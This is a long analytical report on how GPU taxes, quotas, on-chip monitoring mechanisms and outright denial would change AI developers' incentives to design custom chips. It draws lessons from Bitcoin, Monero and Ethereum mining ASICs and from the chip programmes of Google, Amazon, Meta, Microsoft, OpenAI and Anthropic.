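A tax on GPUs raises t by less than the tax rate, because it applies to chips, not buildings or power. If chips are 60% of the total cost, a 50% tax gives a t of 0.3.

Nvidia could also absorb some of the tax. The GPU module that costs about $6,400 to make sells for about $25,600. Under a 50% tax, Nvidia could cut its price to about $17,100, leaving the buyer's total unchanged, and still keep a gross margin of about 62%. It has little reason to do so while buyers are queuing for GPUs, but it could if the tax made custom chips a serious threat, and t would then shrink.

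Nvidia could also cut its price with no control in force. If the cut lowered the total cost of GPU work by 12%, a custom chip with an r of 0.8 would save 8% of the old GPU bill instead of 20%, and the break-even point would rise from $2.5 billion to $6.25 billion. A developer might start a chip programme partly to get this discount.

A permit queue works somewhat like a tax. If the price of GPU work falls 30% a year, a developer that pays today's price and waits six months for delivery pays about 20% more per unit of work than the going rate at delivery. A predictable queue would cost less, because the developer could order early.

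The chip takes years to arrive, so the developer also has to guess whether the control will last. Suppose the chip has an r of 1.1, the tax gives a t of 0.3, and there is an even chance that the government repeals the tax before the chip is ready. If the tax stays, the chip saves 20% of the GPU bill. If the government repeals it, the developer shelves the chip. The average saving is therefore 10%, so the threshold rises from $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

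### A quota

Beyond a quota's limit, a custom chip replaces no GPUs, so its benefit is the value of the extra work. Let Q be the GPU spending that the quota blocks, and v the value the developer would have got from each dollar of it. Then

gain = Q(v − r) − N

which breaks even when Q = N / (v − r). This is the earlier formula with v in place of 1 + t, so a quota acts like a tax whose rate depends on how badly the developer wants the next GPU.

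Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of v. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion, a little over two dollars for each dollar of computing. This ratio overstates v if adding computing power also means spending more on staff, marketing and other things. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the second quarter were $10.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Subtracting the other $5 billion of expenses from revenue leaves about $1.17 for each dollar of computing.

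The difference between these two estimates is large enough to determine whether a custom chip pays. If r is 1.1, the chip pays once a quota blocks about $0.5 billion of GPU spending when v is 2.1, but about $7 billion when v is 1.17.

Both figures are averages over all of Anthropic's computing, but a developer under a quota cares about the value of one more chip. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Revenue was therefore more than five dollars for each dollar spent on serving. If customers are waiting for capacity, an extra chip that only serves models could be worth far more than the averages suggest.

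Anthropic's purchases also show that it values extra computing power at more than the usual price, so its v must have been above 1 before any government limited its purchases. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year deals (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

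A developer can get around a quota on GPUs more easily than a ban by building a specialized chip. Under a quota, it can keep its permitted GPUs for training and research, where it needs flexibility, and move the steadier work of serving customers to the custom chip. That chip only has to be good at serving customers, even if the developer would have used the missing GPUs for training or research.

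### A required on-chip mechanism

A mechanism that monitors or limits GPUs adds a cost of two kinds, lost speed and unwanted supervision:

t = s / (1 − s) + m

Here s is the fraction of speed lost, and m is what the developer would pay to avoid supervision, as a fraction of its GPU bill. A 2% slowdown adds about 2% to the cost of the work, and a 25% slowdown adds 33%.

A location check based on occasional timed signals should barely slow a chip. A limit on fast communication between chips might hardly affect a model that runs on eight GPUs but make a frontier training run impractical. The same limit could therefore put t near zero for serving customers and very high for training.

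An on-chip licence costs little while it works, but a fault could stop the developer's chips. At two dollars of revenue per computing dollar, a $10 billion cluster brings in about $55 million a day. Losing one day a year would add about half a percent to t, and losing a week would add only about 4%.

If the mechanism barely slows the GPU, the decision depends on r and m. Suppose a developer has a $10 billion GPU bill and a custom chip that is 5% more expensive to use. Moving everything to the chip would add $0.5 billion in running costs and $0.5 billion in design costs, or 10% of the GPU bill. For a developer with a $1 billion bill and the same design cost, the increase would be 55%. Few companies would pay that much for privacy alone, though one that planned to break the rules might.

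But if the custom chip is 10% cheaper to use, the developer with the $10 billion bill saves $0.5 billion after design costs. It would switch for the savings even if it had no objection to supervision, and switching would take it out of the monitored system. A monitoring rule that covers only GPUs is therefore weakest against developers whose custom chips already pay for themselves.

### Complete denial

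A developer that can't get GPUs at any price has no GPU bill to save on. It has to compare the value of computing power that comes late, from a worse chip, with the whole cost of getting it. If d is the fraction of value left after the wait, building pays when

dvS > rS + N

where S is what the same work would have cost on GPUs. Take $10 billion of GPU work that would have been worth $20 billion if the developer could have started at once, and a custom chip with an r of 1.5. The full cost is $15.5 billion, so the project pays only if at least 78% of the value survives the wait. If the work would have been worth $50 billion, 31% is enough.

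The design accounts for only about 3% of that cost, so a developer that has been cut off can afford to spend heavily on improving its odds of getting a working chip. If one design has an even chance of working, adding a second, independent design raises the chance that at least one works to 75%, for an extra $0.5 billion. Failure is also worse than under a tax, because the developer has no GPUs to return to.

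Controls rarely cut a developer off from GPUs completely. The developer may still be able to rent them abroad, keep older ones running or buy weaker chips that the rules allow, and a custom chip has to beat those options too. The developer may also buy from a domestic chip company, which can spread one design cost over many customers. A government that wants to be independent of foreign suppliers may pay for chips that no developer would build for profit.

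### How frontier developers' spending compares

Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing gives the clearest recent figures. It reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first six months of the year, a rate of about $18 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic's spending passes the $2.5 billion threshold for an r of 0.8 in under two months, and the $10 billion threshold for an r of 0.95 in about seven.

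That comparison overstates the case for building, because no single chip would replace all of this spending. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Anthropic's planned chip is for inference, or running finished models. If less than a third of computing costs go on serving customers, the relevant spending in the first half of 2026 was under $3 billion, or under $6 billion a year. This still passes comfortably if r is 0.8. If r is 0.95, it falls short when counted over one year but might pass over two.

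Anthropic also runs much of its computing on chips other than GPUs, using Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs alongside Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini describes software, built over years, that assigns work among them. Anthropic still spends heavily on GPUs. Its first contract for SpaceX's Nvidia-based clusters cost $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

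If a control covered only GPUs, Anthropic's quickest response would be to order more TPUs and Trainium chips, which already run its models and need no new design. Its own chip would then have to be cheaper than those, so the relevant r could be higher than a comparison with Nvidia suggests. Long contracts further limit what a custom chip could save, because the company can't recover money it has already promised to other suppliers. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

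OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but its plan to install Jalapeño and its successors at gigawatt scale gives an idea of the economics. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, one gigawatt would run 500,000 chips. Spread over that many chips, the design cost would add $1,000 to each. A partner with a 50% margin would sell the chip for $12,800 less than the $25,600 GPU. If each chip did the same work as a GPU, that saving would cover the design cost after about 39,000 chips.

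It is harder to establish whether they do equal work. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Jalapeño beats Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on efficiency and throughput. This suggests that r is below 1 for inference, but energy is only part of TCO, and the comparison doesn't cover Nvidia's later GPUs.

### Would a control change the decision?

The largest developers are already building their own chips without a control on GPUs pushing them to do so. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June 2026. In August, Anthropic said it was hiring a team to design chips together with its models, so that Claude would run faster and more efficiently, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. For companies of this size, the design cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and they have enough reason to try even when they are unsure of the result.

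However, scarcity may already have had some of the effect that a control would have. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) presents the team as a response to a shortage of processors. A developer that pays extra for short-term computing already faces a positive t. If the shortage eased, some of these programmes might look less attractive, and a later control would have more influence on whether they continued.

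A control would have a larger effect on how much work the developer moves to its chip. Once the developer has paid for the design, N no longer matters, and it gains by moving any further job for which r is below 1 + t. For example, a developer with a $20 billion GPU bill might have a custom chip with an r of 0.8 on the 30% of its work that serves customers, 1.05 on another 40%, and 1.35 on the rest, which is frontier training. With no control, it would still build the chip and move $6 billion of work to it. If a control raised GPU costs by 30%, it would move $14 billion.

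Custom chips' market share could also swing from one generation to the next, and TD Cowen doesn't expect it to stabilize. It expects even a single hyperscaler to use both merchant and custom chips, because relying only on custom chips is too risky when a project can fail. A control on GPUs would make companies more likely to put a weak generation of custom chips into production.

Higher GPU costs also make a custom chip pay sooner. For a chip with an r of 0.95, a 30% rise in GPU costs lowers the threshold from $10 billion to $1.4 billion. A developer whose GPU bill doubles every year would reach the lower figure almost three years earlier.

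Controls are most likely to change the decision for developers with GPU bills of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion, and for larger ones whose chips would be slightly worse value than GPUs. TD Cowen argues that few companies have the scale to compete in custom chips, but AI-assisted design could widen that group. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a 15-person team using Claude for chip engineering, and cites an estimate that Claude could shorten design times compared with those at Nvidia and AMD. A team that small presumably leaves much of the physical design to partners. But if the whole fixed cost fell to $100 million and controls raised GPU costs by 30%, a chip with an r of 1.1 would pay at only $0.5 billion of spending. Without controls, the same chip would never pay, however cheap the design became.

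## What does cryptocurrency mining show about how fast custom chips replace GPUs?

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin record payments in a public ledger. Miners compete to add the next batch of entries by running computers that make guesses until one passes a mathematical test. The winner receives new coins, so miners want hardware that makes as many guesses as possible for its price and electricity use.

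Custom chips replaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining soon after arriving in 2013, but they struggled to beat GPUs in Ethereum mining. AI resembles Ethereum mining more than Bitcoin mining in most of the ways that matter to a chip designer, though a few differences make custom chips more attractive for AI than for either kind of mining.

### Bitcoin's move from GPUs to custom chips

Bitcoin mining started in January 2009 on ordinary processors (CPUs). *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) dates the first public software for mining on Nvidia GPUs to September 2010. Enthusiasts built frames that held five graphics cards each, and successful miners moved to warehouses because homes couldn't supply enough power.

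In June 2011 miners began using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. FPGAs were up to five times as energy-efficient as GPUs, but they cost more for the same speed and took a year or two to pay off. Custom chips arrived in January 2013, before FPGAs could replace GPUs.

| Hardware | Arrival in Bitcoin mining | Process node | Watts per billion guesses a second |
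|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | – | 2,400 |
| GPU | September 2010 | 28 nm | 420 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | – | 45 |
| ASICMiner chip | January 2013 | 130 nm | 7.6 |
| Avalon chip | January 2013 | 110 nm | 9.1 |
| Butterfly Labs chip | 2013 | 65 nm | 6 |
| BitFury chip | Mid-2013 | 55 nm | 0.8 |
| Best 28 nm chips | From late 2013 | 28 nm | 0.7 |
| BitFury's later chip | By 2017 | 16 nm | 0.07 |

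The CPU and GPU figures come from Magaki and colleagues and are for later models than the first miners had. The other figures come from Taylor or are calculated from the speeds and power draws he gives.

Taylor calculates that ASICMiner's chip was 40 times as energy-efficient as the AMD GPU in the table and 4.4 times cheaper for the same speed. The table's figures give an efficiency ratio of 55, because they use a higher power draw for the GPU. The custom chip had these advantages even though its process node was about four generations older.

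Custom chips suit Bitcoin mining because Bitcoin's test, based on a function called SHA-256, repeats the same simple additions and bit operations in the same order. A GPU has to fetch an instruction, read the numbers and write back the result at each step. A custom chip can have the whole sequence built into its wiring, like an assembly line, and finish one guess every clock cycle. Avalon's chip was about 4 millimetres square, and ZeptoBars' *Avalon* (2013) found that it matched an AMD 6970 graphics card while drawing about 2.5 watts.

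The companies that made these chips were tiny. ASICMiner's three founders started in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. In August they sold shares on an online exchange for about $160,000. They finalised the chip's specification by 22 September, had working boards by the end of January, and were mining in February, about seven months after they began. Taylor's figures imply that they raised roughly 16,400 bitcoins, about two days' income for all miners, who together earned 7,200 a day at the time. At that cost, the chip easily passed any break-even test, including the two-for-two rule.

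Avalon took advance orders for 300 machines at $1,299 each, or about $390,000. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in orders on its first day, compared with a mask cost of about $500,000. In an earlier paper quoted by Bitcoin Wiki, Taylor contrasts such budgets with the $100 million or more that chip projects on the previous generation of technology reportedly cost.

Avalon's 300 machines were also roughly enough to exceed the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, by the calculation in Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*.

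Bitcoin's rules made the switch to custom chips hard on miners who still used GPUs. The software adjusts the difficulty of the test about every two weeks so that miners add a batch of entries roughly every ten minutes, however much hardware they run. New machines therefore reduce the income of old ones, and an owner unplugs a GPU once it earns less than its electricity costs. At the average growth rate up to 2017, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. A buyer whose machine arrived a year late, as happened to some Butterfly Labs customers, would have missed about 96% of those lifetime bitcoins.

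After that, each new chip had to beat other custom chips, and development became more expensive. Designers moved from 130 nm to 16 nm in two and a half years, and Taylor counted more than 37 chip projects by 2017. Two startups, HashFast and CoinTerra, released 28 nm chips soon after BitFury had deployed huge numbers of efficient 55 nm ones, and both went out of business. Several surviving companies stopped relying on outside customers and filled their own data centres. They could then design the chip, machine and building together, and start mining as soon as the chips came back from the foundry.

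### Litecoin, Monero and Ethereum

Other developers tried to keep custom chips out by choosing mining algorithms that needed a lot of memory. Litecoin, launched in October 2011, used one called scrypt. Requiring more memory would have kept custom chips out for longer, but every computer that checks the ledger also has to run the algorithm. According to *Equihash*, a paper on a later mining algorithm, Litecoin had to limit the requirement to 128 kilobytes to keep checking fast. That much memory fits easily on a chip, and custom miners were on sale by 2014.

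Magaki and colleagues designed 28 nm chips for Bitcoin and Litecoin mining and compared them with an AMD GPU also made at 28 nm, so a newer manufacturing process doesn't explain the difference. The Bitcoin chip cut the total cost of ownership by a factor of 1,057, and the Litecoin chip by a factor of 155. Litecoin mining's greater need for memory reduced the advantage, but the saving was still far more than enough for custom chips to replace GPUs.

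Monero, launched in April 2014, needed 2 megabytes of memory for each guess. That memory would take up nearly all of a custom chip, leaving room for fewer guesses at a time. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP 1057*, a proposal for a new Ethereum mining algorithm, estimates the custom chip's potential gain over a GPU at about 50 times. BitMEX's *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* roughly calculates it at 88 times.

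Miners hid these chips at first. DSHR's Blog (2018) quotes David Vorick, head of the mining-chip company Obelisk, as saying that secret Monero chips had been running since early 2017 and supplied more than half of the network's computing power for almost a year. CoinDesk (2018) reports that Vorick also thought it safe to assume that any currency paying miners over $20 million a year had secret custom chips or soon would. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining chips, called this a "conspiracy theory". But Bitmain started selling a Monero machine soon after Monero's developers announced that they would change the algorithm, and BitMEX took the timing as a sign that Bitmain might have been mining secretly.

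dEBRYUNE and dnaleor (2018), in *PoW change and key reuse*, set out the developers' plan to alter the algorithm slightly at every scheduled update, twice a year. GPU and CPU owners would only need new software, but a chip with the old algorithm wired into it would stop earning. After the first change, in April 2018, Monero's total computing power fell sharply. Some miners carried on with the old rules as a separate currency called Monero Original. It was worth less than Monero but had more computing power behind it, since the stranded chips had little else to mine.

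Changing the algorithm every six months worked because designing a new chip took at least as long. In *ASIC design for mining*, Vorick estimated that a streamlined 14 nm project would take at least about six months, with masks costing $3–5 million. That time included foundry work, which took 75 to 100 days for a similar 16 nm chip. A chip begun after one change would therefore be ready at about the time of the next. Vorick expected the tactic to work for only another year or two, because at least two companies were developing more flexible mining chips that could adapt to the changes and still outperform GPUs. Monero changed its algorithm again in October 2018 and March 2019, then switched in November 2019 to RandomX, which runs randomly generated programs and favours ordinary CPUs.

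dEBRYUNE and dnaleor also worried about governments. A few companies make all the specialised chips, they argued, so a government could require a remote off switch or license the owners, whereas licensing general-purpose hardware was probably infeasible. By that reasoning, moving from GPUs to custom chips makes computing easier to control.

Ethereum, launched in July 2015, resisted custom chips best. Its mining algorithm constantly reads from a dataset too large to fit on the processor, so most of the work is fetching data from separate memory chips. Bitmain's first Ethereum machine, due to ship in July 2018, made 180 million guesses a second on 800 watts. A good GPU made 32 million on 200 watts, so BitMEX calculated that the machine made only 1.4 times as many guesses per watt and wondered whether it contained a true custom chip. Ethereum Improvement Proposals estimates a potential gain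 of about two times and says that custom chips may have supplied up to 40% of Ethereum's mining power.

A simple formula shows why memory matters so much. Suppose that a fraction m of a GPU's energy goes on memory access that any chip would need, and that a custom chip does everything else g times as efficiently. Its overall gain is

gain = 1 / (m + (1 − m) / g)

If m is zero, the overall gain is g. If m is 10%, a g of 1,000 gives an overall gain of about 10, and if m is 50%, the same g gives a gain of just under 2. A custom chip can do somewhat better if its designers also reduce the energy used on memory.

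| Currency | Main demand on the chip | Launch to first custom chips | Estimated gain over a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Arithmetic | 4 years | About 1,000 times |
| Litecoin | 128 kilobytes of memory | About 2½ years | 155 to 1,000 times |
| Monero | 2 megabytes of memory | Just under 3 years | 50 to 88 times |
| Ethereum | Large external memory | About 3 years | 1.4 to 2 times |

The estimates use different measures, including energy and total cost, so only large differences between them are informative. The time before custom chips arrived varied far less between cryptocurrencies than the chips' advantage over GPUs did. Litecoin, Monero and Ethereum used algorithms designed to resist custom chips, but the chips took no longer to arrive than they had for Bitcoin, probably because chip companies responded to how much money there was to earn. The design of the algorithm did determine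 how large the chips' advantage over GPUs was.

A constantly changing task also reduces the gain from a custom chip. *EIP 1057* proposed a new algorithm, ProgPoW, that would have added a random sequence of calculations that changed about every two minutes and used nearly every part of a GPU. Its designers expected a custom chip to gain only 1.1 to 1.2 times, mostly by leaving out graphics circuits and some kinds of arithmetic. Vorick, whose company made mining chips, guessed that the gain would be between 3 and 30 times. Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW, so neither estimate was tested there.

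### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

The closest precedent for a control on GPUs came from Nvidia itself. In February 2021, during a severe shortage of graphics cards, it announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while running games normally. In May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of mining cards, CMP, which had no display outputs and so were of little use to gamers.

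This was a loose on-chip mechanism, since miners could still use older Nvidia cards, AMD cards, CMP cards or limited cards at reduced speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit. Independent software recovered much of the lost speed later in 2021, and by May 2022 miners could get all of it back.

Miners bought fewer CMP cards than Nvidia had hoped. Nvidia reported CMP sales of $155 million in the quarter to early May 2021, then $266 million, $105 million and $24 million in the next three quarters. It had forecast $400 million for the quarter in which it sold $266 million. The total of $550 million was about 4% of its gaming revenue that year. Ethereum's total mining power more than doubled between the announcement and the spring of 2022, so miners were still finding hardware.

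The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, explains much of that growth. It was about $1,900 when Nvidia announced the limit and peaked at around $4,800 in November 2021. If total mining power had stayed the same, a half-speed card would have earned as much at $3,800 as a full-speed card did at $1,900. The higher price could therefore offset the limit for a while, so the growth in mining doesn't prove that the limit had no effect.

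Ether's price doesn't explain CMP sales well, however. Sales fell by more than half between August and October 2021, while ether was rising. A likelier cause is that the mining limit on gaming cards had weakened, which made those cards more useful to miners again. Another likely cause is Ethereum's long-standing plan to abolish mining, because miners could sell gaming cards to gamers when mining ended, but few people would want a used CMP card.

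The same plan discouraged custom chips even more strongly. Bitmain announced the Antminer E9, a much faster Ethereum machine, in April 2021 but began deliveries only in mid-2022. Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, so buyers had a couple of months to earn their money back. Custom machines may have gained some share before then, but it is hard to say how much because the ledger doesn't record which hardware found each result. The estimate of up to 40% dates from before the limit.

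Ethereum miners had an end date in view, and the limit started to fail sooner than anyone could have designed a chip to avoid it, so their case doesn't show that a control on AI chips would prompt little custom design. Their first response, turning to hardware that already existed, is probably a better guide. Anthropic could similarly order more TPUs and Trainium chips before any chip of its own was ready.

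### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bitcoin's algorithm hasn't changed since 2009, so engineers can spend a year or more arranging a chip's circuits by hand. AI models change every few months, which favours GPUs. But most of the changes leave matrix multiplication as the main operation, and a custom AI chip is programmable, like the flexible mining chips that Vorick expected to survive Monero's updates. A frontier developer can also design its next model to suit its chip. Monero's chip makers had no control over the mining algorithm, which Monero's developers were changing specifically to make custom chips useless.

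Custom chips offer a much smaller gain over GPUs in AI than they did in Bitcoin mining, although the gain in AI was large at first. Xie and colleagues report that a server with Google's first TPU was 14 to 16 times as power-efficient as one with Nvidia's K80 GPU. Nvidia then closed much of the gap by building matrix units into its GPUs, and custom AI chips have to compete with GPUs that it keeps redesigning for AI. Nvidia had no comparable reason to add Bitcoin circuits to its graphics cards because, as DSHR's Blog points out, mining was never the main use of GPUs.

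Price, however, favors custom chips more in AI than it did in Bitcoin mining. The AMD card that miners used cost $450, so a custom chip's advantage had to come mainly from better engineering. Nvidia's markup on AI chips is so high that a developer can save money with a custom chip that is no more efficient than a GPU. Mining offers no good precedent for these savings, which probably matter more than any of the technical differences.

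AI's demand for memory is much closer to that of Ethereum mining than Bitcoin mining. When a model is writing an answer, memory speed limits it on both GPUs and custom chips, which limits how much specialisation can help. Reading prompts and training depend more on arithmetic, so a custom chip can gain more there, though training brings other difficulties.

One difference between mining and training is networking. Each Bitcoin chip makes its own guesses and needs almost no contact with the others, and a broken circuit may reduce one chip's output only slightly. Training a frontier model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection or a failed chip can delay the rest. Even the neural-network design that Magaki and colleagues modelled in 2016 needed fast links to spread one network across as many as 64 processors. Custom chips are therefore harder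 to use for training than one would expect from the history of mining. Running trained models for customers is closer to mining, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

Software is another advantage for GPUs in AI. Taylor prints the core of a Bitcoin mining program in a few lines, but an AI chip needs system software that developers must keep updating for new models. Xie and colleagues describe how Google split the first TPU's software into a small, stable layer that controls the hardware and a larger, frequently changing layer that translates programs. But a frontier developer can focus on its own few models, and AI can now write much of the code.

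Bitcoin is perhaps most misleading as a guide to which process node a custom AI chip would need. ASICMiner could use cheap 130 nm technology because specialisation gave it such a large lead. A custom AI chip that is only slightly more efficient than a GPU can't give up four generations of manufacturing progress and still compete. It needs a recent node, so its developer must pay far more for design and wait in the same factory queues as Nvidia. A developer that has lost all access to GPUs might still accept an older node, since it couldn't buy a GPU instead.

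Experience with mining chips can carry over to AI despite these differences. In April 2018, TSMC's co-chief executive expected Bitmain to move slowly into AI, according to BitMEX. Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip company, has links to Bitmain.

Even good custom AI chips would probably replace GPUs more slowly than custom Bitcoin chips did. When one miner installed better machines, everyone else's machines earned fewer coins, and owners soon switched them off because they no longer covered their electricity costs. A rival's new AI chip may lower the price of AI services, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work a GPU can do. While computing power is scarce, a developer can keep running its old GPUs alongside its custom chips, and controls on new GPUs would give it more reason to do so.

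## Why do large AI companies already design their own chips, and how well has it worked?

American AI companies began designing their own accelerators while they could legally buy any GPU on the market, so their record shows how far developers move to custom chips without controls. Developers now train and run frontier models on Google's and Amazon's chips at very large scale. Meta and Microsoft have spent years developing their own chips but still rely mainly on GPUs. OpenAI's first chip did more work per watt than Nvidia's GPUs in early tests, but most of the chips won't arrive until late 2027.

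Large AI companies design their own chips to save money, get around shortages and do more work with a limited supply of electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention regulation when they explain their chips. If a control took GPUs away from a developer with no chip of its own, the quickest replacement would be another company's custom chips, which Anthropic already uses heavily.

### Google and Amazon

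Google began work on the TPU in 2013, when its engineers calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing power its data centres needed. The first TPU went into service in 2015 and could only run finished models. The second, announced in 2017, could also train them. Google is now on its eighth generation, which has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and for running models (TPU 8i).

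Google designs the chip's overall architecture, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. For the eighth generation, Google gave the training chip to Broadcom and the other chip to MediaTek, according to the broker GO Markets. Having MediaTek as an alternative presumably helps Google bargain over Broadcom's margin.

Google DeepMind trains and runs its models, including Gemini, on TPUs, so a developer can reach the frontier without GPUs. But Google had been using TPUs for eight years when it released the first Gemini model.

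Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100 GPU. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The measure ignores memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

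Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. It announced Inferentia, a chip for running models, in 2018 and Trainium in 2020. Trainium3 became available in December 2025. The best-known user is Anthropic, which uses Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Claude. The campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of these chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon's total is uncertain, because estimates rely on indirect evidence and large data centres only give a minimum. Nvidia had still supplied most of the computing power Amazon owned at the end of 2025.

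### Meta and Microsoft

Meta abandoned an early chip for running models in 2022, after a small trial went badly, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It announced the first of its MTIA chips in 2023, and has used the series mainly to choose which posts and adverts people see. In March 2026 it presented four more, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, and the later ones are mostly meant for running generative models. A month later, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that delays to Meta's chips were raising demand for GPUs.

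Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023, partly to depend less on Nvidia. Ma and Liu reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chip Effort Falls Behind* that the next one was taking much longer than expected, and warned that the delay could make the chip even less competitive with Nvidia's once mass production began. Microsoft launched it as Maia 200 in January 2026, mainly for running models.

| Programme | Announced | Latest generation | Main AI work | Scale |
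|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2016 | Eighth (TPU 8t and 8i) | Trains and runs frontier models | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium | 2020 | Trainium3 | Trains and runs frontier models | At least 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Meta MTIA | 2023 | MTIA 300 to 500 | Recommendations, with generative models planned | Far fewer chips than Google or Amazon |
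| Microsoft Maia | 2023 | Maia 200 | Runs models | Far fewer chips than Google or Amazon |

Financial incentives alone don't explain the difference, since Meta and Microsoft could also have avoided paying Nvidia's margin. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, point out that both companies have been designing chips for much longer than OpenAI and that their programmes still haven't succeeded. Microsoft's task may have been harder because many of the models it ran came from OpenAI, so Microsoft's chip designers had less say over the models their chip would have to run.

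Two of the four programmes succeeded, which also makes the even odds used in the break-even calculations look reasonable, although four is a tiny sample and each programme has produced several chips. Meta's response to its setbacks is more informative. It bought GPUs in 2022 when its chip fell short of expectations, and needed more in 2026 when its new chips were late. Under a strict GPU control, it couldn't have bought them either time.

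### How much AI computing power is already custom?

The answer depends on whether analysts count chips, servers or computing power.

Custom chips' share looks largest when measured by the number of chips shipped. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that 26.0 million high-end accelerators will ship in 2027. Custom chips would make up 15.3 million of these, or 59%, and outnumber GPUs for the first time. The forecast growth rates imply that 7.2 million custom chips shipped in 2026, or 46% of the total. Nvidia would still be the largest supplier in 2027, with 9.1 million chips, followed by Google with 8.0 million.

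TrendForce (2026) counts servers instead. In March 2026 it expected servers with custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped that year and nearly 40% by 2030. In April it lowered its 2026 estimate slightly because of Meta's delays.

DIGITIMES also counts servers but gets a very different result from TrendForce. Its *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that TPU servers will make up more than 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027, putting Google ahead of Nvidia. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Recent TPU servers hold four chips each, so 8.0 million TPUs would fill 2.0 million servers, or 43% of the total. Some Nvidia servers hold eight GPUs, so Nvidia could ship more chips than Google in fewer servers.

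Computing power is the most useful measure for judging a control. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. TPUs made up almost 20% of that, and the Trainium chips at Project Rainier bring the custom share to about 22%. Amazon's other chips would raise it further. This share covers all chips sold since 2022, so it lags behind the custom share of new sales.

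For 2027, suppose the average custom chip has a times the computing power of the average GPU. With 15.3 million custom chips and 10.7 million GPUs,

custom share = 15.3a / (15.3a + 10.7)

The share is 59% if the chips are equally powerful, 42% if a custom chip has half the power of a GPU, and 32% if it has a third. Even 32% would be a large increase on the installed stock.

DIGITIMES expects shipments of custom chips to grow by about 8 million in 2027 without a GPU control on American developers. If Washington imposed a control at the start of that year, growth of that size wouldn't count as leakage, because it was already expected.

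A GPU-only control would also affect developers unequally. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an estimate that assumes all its chips were Nvidia GPUs. If a control halved each company's GPUs, Google would lose about an eighth of its computing power and OpenAI about half. A government that cared about competition might object to this inequality more than to the leakage.

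### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the clearest recent case of a frontier developer going from no chip to a competitive one. OpenAI says it took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, also dates Broadcom's involvement to 2024.

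| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring its chip team |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing finished chips |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first detailed results |
| End of 2026 | First deployment due |
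| Late 2027 | Most of the chips due |

The 16-month figure is the relevant one for a developer that has just lost its GPUs and has no chip team, but it covers only the time to tape-out. OpenAI needs another two years after that to get most of its chips, so the whole project takes more than three years, despite one of the fastest design phases in the industry.

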